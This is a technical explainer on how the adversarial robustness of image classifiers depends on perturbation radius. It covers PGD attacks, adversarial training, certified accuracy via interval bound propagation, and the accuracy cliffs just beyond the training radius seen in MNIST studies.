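# How the robustness of image classifiers depends on perturbation size, and whether adversarial training protects beyond the size it was trained on

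## Perturbation size, attacks and the two ways of measuring robustness

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "pig" or "airliner". Most are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting many numerical weights until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly. A trained network can label nearly every new picture of the same kind correctly and still fail when someone deliberately alters a picture. In the standard illustration, which Mądry and Kolter give in *Adversarial Robustness*, the slides of a conference tutorial, a network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. When a particular noise pattern, multiplied by 0.005, is added to the photograph, the same network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence, although a person sees the same pig in both versions. Random noise of that strength seldom has this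 effect, so someone has to compute the pattern for the purpose. Researchers call the pattern an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

The best-known defence, adversarial training, trains the network on images altered to fool it. The user must choose the maximum size of these alterations in advance. We can determine how well the training protects against smaller or larger alterations partly by mathematics and partly by experiment.

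### The size of a perturbation

Write a picture as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel, and the perturbation as a second list $\delta$ of the same length, so that the network receives $x + \delta$. Two measures of size dominate the field. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, and the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}.$$

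The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the upper limit on either norm. Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker may change every number by up to $\varepsilon$, so the permitted pictures fill a cube around the original. Under an l2 limit, they fill a round ball, and a big change to a few pixels leaves less room to change the rest. Papers call both shapes "balls". A norm and a radius together define a threat model, which is the full set of changes the attacker may make. Some threat models don't use a norm and instead allow small rotations or shifts of the picture.

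Two l-infinity settings recur in the literature. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) trained and tested at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and at 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The 8 is in steps on the 0-to-255 scale of a colour channel, which is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as the reference radius for CIFAR-10.

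These customary radii have little justification. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) looked for one in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* and found none. For MNIST, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a partial argument in a footnote to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They note that almost every pixel is either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits easily after every pixel has shifted by up to 0.25 in either direction.

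A radius means little without its norm. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so 3,072 numbers. Change each of them by the full 8/255, about 0.031, and the perturbation has an l2 length of

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 55.4 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74.$$

The usual l2 radius on the same dataset is 0.5, and neither the l2 ball nor the l-infinity cube contains the other. The corners of the cube are about three and a half times as far from the original image as the l2 ball reaches, but an l2 attacker with a radius of 0.5 can change a single number by sixteen times the l-infinity limit of 8/255.

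The large number of dimensions also explains much of why such faint changes work. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear score, in which the classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by $\varepsilon mn$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is their average absolute weight. With 3,072 inputs and a radius of 8/255, the shift is about $96m$, whereas changing one typical input from 0 to 1 shifts the score by only about $m$. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

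### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Both attack and defence work on the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Ordinary training changes $\theta$ to bring the loss down. An attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and changes the picture to drive the loss up. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps, and for an l-infinity radius each step is

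$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)),\; x-\varepsilon,\; x+\varepsilon\big).$$

The attack begins at the original picture $x$ or at a random point in the cube around it. It computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a tiny increase in each pixel value. It then moves every value by the same step $\alpha$, up where an increase raises the loss and down where an increase lowers it. Next, it moves any value more than $\varepsilon$ from its original back to the edge of the cube, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back into that range. The attack repeats these steps from the new picture as many times as the attacker's computing power allows. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$.

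A two-pixel image illustrates the procedure. Suppose the classifier's score is $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$ and a positive score means the correct label. The image (0.6, 0.3) scores 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attack lowers the first pixel and raises the second. With a radius of 0.1 and steps of 0.05, the first step leads to (0.55, 0.35), which scores 0.25, and the second to (0.5, 0.4), which scores 0.1. A third step would reach (0.45, 0.45), where the score is −0.05 and the label flips. But each pixel would then differ from the original by 0.15, which exceeds the radius, so clipping returns the image to (0.5, 0.4). The attack therefore fails at a radius of 0.1, though it would succeed at 0.15.

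PGD always finds the worst perturbation for a linear score, because the gradient has the same sign pattern everywhere. In a deep network the gradient varies across inputs, so PGD may stop at a local maximum of the loss even when another image in the cube of allowed perturbations has a higher loss.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

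$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe a training loop in which each round starts with a batch of labelled pictures. The trainer searches for the worst perturbation of each picture against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed pictures instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies following the gradient at the worst point, though deep networks do not strictly meet its conditions. With $k$ PGD steps per picture, training takes about $k + 1$ times as long as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of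 size 2 on CIFAR-10, enough in both cases to move from the centre of the cube to its edge.

The $\varepsilon$ in this objective is the training radius. The objective has no term for pictures beyond that radius.

### Attacked accuracy and certified accuracy

Researchers test a trained classifier against perturbations up to a test radius, which may differ from the training radius. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures it labels correctly. Its true robust accuracy at a given radius is the share it labels correctly under every permitted perturbation, which is usually impractical to compute for a deep network. Even for a single picture, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, meaning that the computing time of every known method grows impractically fast as networks get larger. Researchers therefore estimate true robust accuracy using upper and lower bounds.

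Attacked accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right under a particular attack. A successful attack proves that the classifier can fail on that picture, but a picture that survives might still be misclassified under a stronger attack. Attacked accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of true robust accuracy, and it tends to fall as more effort goes into the attack. At a test radius of 0.3, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% against the one-step attack, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps restarted from 20 random points. Its true robust accuracy at that radius was therefore at most 89.3%.

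Certified accuracy approaches from below. A certification method computes a region that is sure to contain every output the network can produce within the radius. Interval bound propagation (IBP), one of the simplest, passes a lower and an upper bound for every unit through the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct label still beats the highest possible score of every other label, no perturbation within the radius can change the answer. Because the bounds are loose, the method also fails on some pictures that are in fact safe. (Another family of methods gives guarantees at a stated level of statistical confidence.) For any classifier and radius, then,

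$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}.$$

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) states the same relation for the loss. The directions are reversed, so an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and a certificate gives an upper bound.

The gap between attacked and certified accuracy depends heavily on how the network was trained. The benchmark *CTBENCH* (2024) includes two MNIST networks tested at a radius of 0.1. One came from certified training, which uses bounds such as those of IBP during training. It reached 98.58% attacked accuracy and 98.52% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.06 of a percentage point. The other came from adversarial training and did slightly better under attack, at 98.95%, but its certified accuracy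 was almost zero. Its true robust accuracy may well be close to 98.95%, but the bounds were too loose to show it.

Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single perturbation that fools the classifier within the certified radius is enough to refute a certificate. An accuracy of 90% under attack already allows for failures, so no single perturbation can refute it.

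### What robustness at one radius implies at another

Under a given norm, a larger radius allows every perturbation that a smaller radius does. A classifier that is truly robust on an image at a radius of 0.3 is therefore robust on it at every smaller radius, and a perturbation of size 0.1 that fools the classifier is also a successful attack at a radius of 0.3.

High robust accuracy at one radius does not guarantee any robust accuracy at larger radii. If a classifier is correct everywhere in the cube of radius 0.3 around each test image, its true robust accuracy at 0.3 is 100% however it classifies points outside those cubes, so its robust accuracy at 0.31 may be zero.

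The nesting argument compares a classifier only with itself, so a network trained at 8/255 can do worse at 2/255 than another network trained at 2/255. The argument also doesn't guarantee that measured robustness is correct, since the attack may be weak. If accuracy under attack rises with the test radius, that is a sign that the search went wrong, because the attacker could have reused the perturbations that worked at the smaller radius. The argument helps only a little when comparing norms. No entry of $\delta$ can exceed its l2 length, so the l-infinity cube of radius 8/255 contains the l2 ball of radius 8/255, and robustness on the cube implies robustness on the ball. But that ball has a radius of only 0.031, while the customary l2 radius is 0.5.

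Any guarantee beyond the known radius needs another premise, and the usual one is a limit on how fast the scores can change. Define the margin $m(x)$ as the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so that the answer is right as long as the margin is positive. A Lipschitz constant for the margin is a number $K$ such that the margin never changes by more than $K$ times the distance moved:

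$$|m(x) - m(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\|.$$

It follows that $m(x+\delta) \ge m(x) - K\|\delta\|$, so the margin stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below the safe radius $m(x)/K$, which is the margin at $x$ divided by the Lipschitz constant.

In the two-pixel example, the margin is the score, 0.4. Moving both pixels by one unit in the worst directions lowers the score by 2 + 1 = 3, so $K$ is 3 for the l-infinity norm. The safe radius is 0.4/3 = 0.133, which agrees with the attack's failure at 0.1 and its success at 0.15. For the l2 norm, $K$ is the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so the safe radius is 0.179, and the nearest point on the boundary is (0.44, 0.38). In both norms the safe radius equals the distance to the boundary, because a linear score has the same slope everywhere. For a deep network, $K$ must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the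 region, so the safe radius is often far below the true distance.

A local estimate is easier to get but proves less. To pick out training pictures that probably lie near a boundary, Jung and Szyller take the margin at a picture and subtract $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of the margin's gradient. This gives the exact value, 0.4 − 3$\varepsilon$, for the two-pixel classifier, but for a deep network it is a guess about distant points based on the slope at one point.

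The same reasoning works outward from the edge of a ball already known to be safe. Suppose the margin is at least $m_0$ everywhere within radius $\varepsilon$, and $K$ limits the slope beyond. Then the classifier is robust out to at least $\varepsilon + m_0/K$. The two-pixel classifier has a score of 0.1 left at the worst corner of the cube of radius 0.1, so its guaranteed radius is again 0.1 + 0.1/3, or about 0.133. Robustness past the training radius therefore depends on the margin left at the edge and the slope beyond it. Adversarial training raises this margin to some extent, since the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but it doesn't directly constrain the slope outside.

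### The accuracy curve

An attacker can look for the perturbation with the highest loss within a fixed radius, or for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that the second search is more informative, because it measures each picture's distance to the decision boundary. Those distances determine accuracy at every test radius. The accuracy curve plots a fixed classifier's accuracy against the test radius, and its height at $\varepsilon$ is the share of pictures whose distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. A picture that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation has distance zero.

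Suppose a test set holds five pictures, all correct before any attack, at distances 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.33.

| Test radius | Pictures still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 0.05 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.05 up to 0.12 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.12 up to 0.20 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.20 up to 0.31 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.31 up to 0.33 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.33 and above | 0 | 0% |

The classifier's accuracy falls by 60 points between radius 0 and radius 0.30, and by the remaining 40 points over the next 0.03. If 0.3 was the training radius, this steep fall just beyond it is a robustness cliff. A test at 0.3 alone could not reveal the cliff, because accuracy there would also be 40% if the last two pictures were at distances of 0.45 and 0.60. In that case, accuracy would stay at 40% until the radius reached 0.45.

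Robustness curves measured with attacks err on the high side, and those built from certificates err on the low side. An attack can only overstate a picture's distance, so Scionis and colleagues treat the curves they obtain as upper estimates. If their attack missed the perturbation of size 0.20 in the example and found one of size 0.26, the curve would show 60% at a radius of 0.22, when the true value is 40%.

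*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of the perturbation radius, but reporting it at a single radius remained common. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one radius. The choice of radius can decide which defence looks best, because the robustness curves of two classifiers may cross. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 test radius for 20 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 of the defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

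Risse and colleagues also explained how training at a single radius could produce distances like those in the table. Training can achieve a low error at the chosen radius by moving the decision boundary until it is just over that distance from the training pictures, and it doesn't have to move the boundary any farther. In networks trained at a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the slope of the measured curve changed at about 0.1. They took this as a possible sign of overfitting to the radius.

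## MNIST classifiers attacked just beyond their training radius

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at a single radius, 0.3, then attacked it with PGD at radii from 0 to 0.5. Its accuracy was at least as high at smaller radii as at 0.3, but it dropped sharply just above 0.3. They plotted the results without giving numbers for the larger radii, so measurements of the drop come from later papers.

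Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, give numbers for a network trained by the same method at 0.3. It labelled 98% of clean digits correctly, 91% under PGD at 0.3, and 15% at 0.4. Accuracy therefore fell by 7 points over the first 0.3 and by 76 points over the next 0.1. In terms of distances, the attack found the nearest adversarial example for about three quarters of the test digits somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4. (They also quote 30% for adversarial training at 0.3, but that is its accuracy under an l2 attack with a radius of 5, so it doesn't conflict with the 15%.)

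Accuracy has to fall by the time the perturbation size reaches 0.5. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker can then turn every digit into the same uniform grey image, so no classifier can do better than guess. A network that scores about 90% at 0.3 must therefore lose about 80 points between 0.3 and 0.5. But the loss doesn't have to start at 0.3, because Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network first at 0.3 and then at 0.4, and it still scored 90% at 0.4.

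### Retraining at 0.4

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) reports that the network released by Mądry and colleagues was only 2.6% accurate at a radius of 0.4. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then trained a new network the same way, but with the radius set to 0.4. After 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, the new network was much less robust than the old one at radii up to 0.3. After 150 epochs, it was more robust than the old one between 0.3 and 0.4, but still somewhat less robust below 0.3. Its accuracy again fell sharply past 0.4.

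The longer training changed the radius at which robustness drops sharply, but didn't prevent the drop. The user still has to guess the attacker's radius in advance, and guessing high somewhat reduces robustness at smaller radii.

### The Voronoi constraint

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trace the problem to the use of balls. They model the pictures of each class as points on a low-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of all possible pictures. A robust classifier has to be right everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of that surface, but adversarial training covers only the balls around the training pictures, which are scattered points on it. For l2 balls, they prove that the share of the region the balls cover is at most of the order of

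$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2} \frac{\varepsilon^k N}{V},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values, $k$ the dimension of the surface, $V$ its $k$-dimensional volume and $N$ the number of training pictures. If $N$ stays fixed while $d - k$ grows, the share goes to zero.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each picture the label of the closest training picture, needs far less data for the same guarantee. Suppose the surfaces of two classes are $2r$ apart and every point on a surface has a training picture of its class within $\delta$. A picture that an attacker has moved by $\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$ from some training picture of its own class and at least $2r - \varepsilon$ from any of the other class. The nearest neighbour therefore has the right label if $\delta < 2(r - \varepsilon)$. Training on balls of radius $r$ guarantees the right label only if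 $\varepsilon + \delta \le r$, so $\delta$ can be only about half as large. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell construct a case in which halving $\delta$ multiplies the required number of training pictures by a factor that grows exponentially with $k$.

Their training method borrows its geometry from the nearest-neighbour rule. In place of a ball, the attacker may search the Voronoi cell of the training picture $x$, which contains every point at least as close to $x$ as to any other training picture $z$:

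$$\mathrm{Vor}(x) = \{x' : \|x - x'\| \le \|z - x'\| \ \text{for all } z \ne x\}.$$

Projecting onto such a cell is hard under the l-infinity norm, so the attack uses a shortcut. It starts at $x$, takes gradient steps, and stops when the next step would bring the picture closer to a training picture of another class than to $x$. It checks only the ten nearest training pictures from each of the other classes, which makes 90 on MNIST.

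The user does not set a radius. If the nearest training image of another class is at a distance $D$ from $x$, then by the triangle inequality every point within $D/2$ of $x$ lies inside the permitted region. The region is therefore larger for a digit that resembles no other class than for a 4 that is nearly a 9.

On MNIST, the Voronoi network's accuracy matched that of Mądry and colleagues' network almost exactly up to a radius of 0.3. At 0.4, the Voronoi network scored 76.3% and theirs scored 2.6%. Averaged over all the radii tested, accuracy was 0.81 for the Voronoi network, 0.67 for the released network, and 0.76 for the one retrained at 0.4 for 150 epochs. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy falls more gradually as the radius grows, the Voronoi network and the standard one both averaged 0.29. The Voronoi network was less accurate on clean images but more robust at larger radii.

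Both figures at 0.4 are upper estimates, so the standard network's sharp drop is not in doubt. The 76.3% is less certain, because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked only with the one-step fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, an early form of PGD. A stronger attack might lower it considerably.

### Varying the radius during training

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) use the term "robustness cliff" in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. They use it when discussing what happens to a robust model if the attacker's limit is slightly larger than the one used in training, which they say people often ask. Their remedy is to let the radius vary from image to image.

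They used a different kind of perturbation, in which the attacker moves brightness from one pixel to its neighbours. The Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness moves and how far, so a radius of 0.5 lets the attacker shift half of the picture's total brightness by one pixel. During training on MNIST, the attack on each picture starts at a radius of 0.1 and multiplies it by 1.4 after every five steps. It stops when it fools the network or has taken 50 steps, by which time the radius has reached about 2.1. The network then trains on the result. Pictures that are easy to attack contribute small perturbations and the others large ones, so the network doesn't have to fit examples that no classifier could get right.

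The Voronoi constraint also gives each picture its own limit, but bases it on the distances between training pictures, whereas Wong and colleagues base it on the network's current weaknesses. Of four MNIST networks, only theirs kept any accuracy under a Wasserstein attack with a radius of up to 2. Its clean accuracy was 96.95%, about two points below that of an ordinary network. None of the other three had trained against this attack, and the comparison included no network trained at a fixed Wasserstein radius. The experiment therefore supports training against Wasserstein attacks, but doesn't show how much the varying radius contributed or whether accuracy would have dropped sharply beyond a fixed one.

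### Distances that gather at the training radius

The accuracy curve is computed from the distances, so the sharp drop in accuracy just past 0.3 and the cluster of distances just past 0.3 are the same fact. Neither explains why training leaves the decision boundary there. The simplest explanation, given by Risse and colleagues, is that training does not reward pushing the boundary much past the training radius.

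Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained an MNIST network at a radius of 0.1 using a certificate in place of an attack. The certificate encloses the network's possible outputs in a larger region with flat sides. For each test digit, they then searched for the largest radius at which the certificate still held. For correctly classified digits, this radius was around 0.007 in an ordinary network and 0.1 in the network trained at 0.1, as they had expected from the training radius.

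These distances are lower bounds, and they are loose for the ordinary network. PGD at 0.1 fooled that network on 81.68% of the digits, so it failed on about 18% even though 0.1 is fourteen times the typical certified distance. The bounds were much tighter for the network trained at 0.1, at least at that radius, where the certificate failed on 5.82% of digits and PGD succeeded on 4.11%. The evidence beyond 0.1 is weaker. Training tightened the certificate only at 0.1, so the certificate might fail just beyond that radius even if the true boundary lies well outside it. Attacks can overestimate robustness where certificates underestimate it, yet the curves that Risse and colleagues measured with attacks also bend at about 0.1 for networks trained at 0.1. Together the two results are better evidence than either alone, although they come from different networks.

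The strongest support for this explanation is that when Khoury and Hadfield-Menell retrained at a radius of 0.4, using the same digits and training method, they found the drop at the new radius.

Training at 0.3 doesn't push the decision boundary farther than 0.3 from the digits, but this doesn't explain why accuracy falls so steeply past that point. For three quarters of the digits, the boundary lies between 0.3 and 0.4 away, yet the explanation is equally compatible with distances scattered from 0.3 to 0.5. Accuracy also falls more gradually on CIFAR-10 under the same training objective, so something about MNIST must make so many digits fail at nearly the same radius.

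### Thresholds in the first layer

MNIST images are almost black and white. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, found that about 82% of pixels are near 0 and 8% are near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. A network can exploit this by ignoring small departures from black.

Mądry and colleagues found such a mechanism when they inspected their own network. The first layer has 32 filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture. Adversarial training had left only three of them in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter merely multiplies every pixel by a constant. The network then subtracts another constant and replaces negative results with zero, so the output for a pixel of value $x$ is

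$$\max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta).$$

With a positive $\alpha$, this is zero for every pixel darker than $\beta/\alpha$. If that threshold is 0.35, raising a black pixel to 0.3 has no effect on the rest of the network, but raising it to 0.4 makes the output nonzero. A second network, trained from different random weights, learned the same kind of filter.

Mądry and colleagues offered this to explain the network's robustness, not the cliff, and their discussion gives no values for the thresholds. But thresholds just above 0.3 would produce a cliff, because the attacker could start using every black pixel in every picture at the same radius. A simplified calculation of the effect's size assumes a classifier that responds only to whether each pixel is above or below a threshold, and a digit of 784 pixels with the proportions that Eykholt and colleagues counted: 643 black pixels, 63 white ones and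 78 greys spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The attacker can push a pixel across the threshold only if the distance between the pixel's value and the threshold is within the radius.

| Attacker's radius | Pixels the attacker can flip, threshold at 0.35 | Pixels the attacker can flip, threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 39 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 54 | 59 |
| 0.4 | 706 | 78 |

With a threshold of 0.35, the share of the image that the attacker controls jumps from 7% to 90% when the radius reaches 0.35. Raising the threshold to 0.5 delays this jump until the radius reaches 0.5.

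Eykholt and colleagues effectively ran this experiment by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before the network received it. Rounding alone raised an ordinarily trained network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 74.64%. At a radius of 0.35, a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method scored 34.88%, while one that combined adversarial training with rounding scored 87.13%. This result would be expected if the position of the threshold determines where accuracy collapses. However, rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which gives a gradient attack little information to use, so some of the gain may come from a weakened attack.

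Learned thresholds cause the same measurement problem. Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy for their MNIST network even against l2 perturbations of length 4.5, some large enough to confuse a person. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found that much of this apparent robustness arose because the attack failed. The thresholds turn the loss into a series of steps, so gradient attacks under the l1 and l2 norms miss adversarial examples that gradient-free attacks find. Under l2 PGD, a network trained against l-infinity perturbations even appeared more robust than one trained against l2 perturbations. The 30% that Shaeiri and colleagues measured with an l2 gradient attack may therefore be too high as well.

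Two findings count against thresholds as a complete explanation. Mądry and colleagues built the features they had observed into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. Rounding may have succeeded where this failed because it removes all changes in brightness above the threshold, while a filter still passes them on. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) found no consistent relation between the number of thresholding filters in an MNIST network and either its accuracy or the failure of gradient attacks. This weakens explanations based on the number of such filters, though the sharp drop in accuracy would depend on how high the thresholds are.

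The two explanations are largely complementary. A network trained at 0.3 benefits from raising its thresholds until a black pixel shifted by 0.3 no longer exceeds them, and gains little from raising them further. That would put the thresholds just above the training radius, and because the background is almost uniformly black, most digits would fail at about the same perturbation size. It would also explain why the cliff moved to 0.4 after retraining. One could test this directly by training networks at several radii and comparing $\beta/\alpha$ in the first layer with the radius at which each network's accuracy collapses.

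## Gowal et al. 2018: certified training and testing at different radii

Mądry and colleagues plotted the accuracy curve of one MNIST network trained at one radius. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained MNIST networks of up to three sizes at four radii, using three defences. They tested every network at radii from 0 to 0.45, measuring robustness by attack and, where they could, also by proof. The final version of the paper, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, has a larger network and more datasets.

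Gowal et al. defend the network by training it on the bounds that IBP computes. Two earlier groups had already done this. Gowal et al. mostly contributed a training procedure that makes the bounds tight enough to be useful.

### Interval bounds, layer by layer

The bounds that IBP passes through the network form an interval for every unit, beginning with the pixels, each of which may lie anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a list of constants $b$. For this step it is easiest to describe the intervals by their centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, which the layer turns into

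$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with all minus signs removed. The centres go through the layer as an ordinary picture would. The half-widths add up whatever the signs of the weights, because the worst case for a unit has each of its inputs at the less favourable end. The new interval runs from $\mu' - r'$ to $\mu' + r'$.

Most layers then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output never falls as its input rises, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval. For example, an interval from −0.1 to 0.5 becomes one from 0 to 0.5. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

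Take a picture with two pixels, (0.6, 0.4), and a network with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 + h_2 - 0.3.$$

A positive score means the correct label. Here the units are 0.2 and 0.5, so the score is 0.4. At a radius of 0.05, IBP gives these intervals:

| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
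| First pixel | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Second pixel | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| First hidden unit | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Second hidden unit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Score | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The lowest possible score is 0.2, so IBP certifies this picture at a radius of 0.05. At radius $\varepsilon$, each hidden unit has a half-width of $2\varepsilon$, and the lower bound on the score is $0.4 - 4\varepsilon$ for radii up to 0.1. The bound is zero at 0.1 and negative beyond it, so IBP certifies only radii below 0.1.

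The true radius is twice that. While both units are positive, the second pixel cancels out and the score is $2x_1 - 0.8$. The ReLU can only raise the score above this value, so within a radius $\varepsilon$ the score is at least $2(0.6 - \varepsilon) - 0.8 = 0.4 - 2\varepsilon$. An attacker therefore needs a radius of 0.2 to reduce the score to zero, for example with the picture (0.4, 0.4).

IBP certifies only half the radius because it bounds the two units separately. The attacker has to raise the second pixel to lower the first unit, but reduce that same pixel to lower the second unit. No image can do both, yet IBP's intervals include the case where both units are at their lowest.

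*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this geometrically, under its older name, the wrapping effect. In its example, a layer turns the square of permitted pictures by 45 degrees and stretches it. IBP can only represent upright boxes, so it encloses the tilted square in a box with twice the area. Each further turn of 45 degrees would multiply the side of the box by another $\sqrt{2}$, or by 32 after ten turns, which is why the bounds can become useless in a deep network.

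But how loose the bound is depends on the weights. A network with the single hidden unit $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5)$ and the score $h - 0.3$ gives the same scores around this picture, and its IBP bound is $0.4 - 2\varepsilon$, which is exact. Training can therefore optimize the weights both to classify well and to keep the intervals narrow.

### Worst-case scores and the final layer

A network for ten digits has ten scores. Call them $z_y$, one for each class $y$. The certificate holds if the correct class still comes first when IBP sets it to its lower bound and every other class to its upper bound:

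$$\hat z_y(\varepsilon) = \begin{cases} \underline{z}_y(\varepsilon) & \text{if } y \text{ is the correct class,} \\ \overline{z}_y(\varepsilon) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Bounding the scores one at a time gives a smaller certified radius than bounding their difference directly. Suppose the two-pixel network had two outputs, $h_1 + 2h_2$ for the correct class and $h_2 + 0.3$ for the other. Their difference is the same score as before. But IBP now bounds the correct class's score below by $1.2 - 6\varepsilon$ and the other's above by $0.8 + 2\varepsilon$. The guaranteed difference is therefore only $0.4 - 8\varepsilon$, and the certified radius falls from 0.1 to 0.05, because the separate bounds use the lowest value of $h_2$ in one output and the highest in the other.

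The final layer is linear, so one can subtract the weights of the two classes and then bound the difference, which restores $0.4 - 4\varepsilon$. Gowal and colleagues do this for each rival class. In ten training runs at a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, including this step in training lowered the median certified error of their small network from 25.67% to 24.94%. It made almost no difference for their large network, 16.33% against 16.39%, perhaps because training a large network can more easily find weights that make the bounds tight anyway.

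### The training loss and the gradual rise of the radius

The training loss mixes ordinary performance with worst-case performance:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $z$ are the scores on the unaltered picture and $\hat z(\varepsilon)$ are the worst-case scores. The second term can overestimate the true worst-case loss but never underestimate it, unlike the loss that PGD finds in adversarial training. In the two-pixel example at a radius of 0.15, the true worst score is 0.1, so the label is safe, but the IBP bound is −0.1. The picture therefore counts as a mistake in the loss, and each training step changes the weights to correct it, sometimes only by narrowing the intervals.

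The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1, which is equivalent to ordinary training, and falls to either 0.5 or 0. Gowal and colleagues tried both and kept the better result. Over the same steps, they raised the radius linearly from 0 to the training radius. On MNIST, the network trained on unaltered digits for 2,000 steps, then with a rising radius for 10,000 steps, and then at the full radius until step 60,000. On CIFAR-10, the radius rose over half of the 100,000 steps.

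Without the gradual rise, none of the MNIST networks learned anything useful at a radius of 0.4. The best reached an accuracy of 11.35%, exactly the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so it probably answered "one" for every digit. At the start of training, the weights are random and the intervals are very wide, so the worst-case loss gives the optimiser little guidance.

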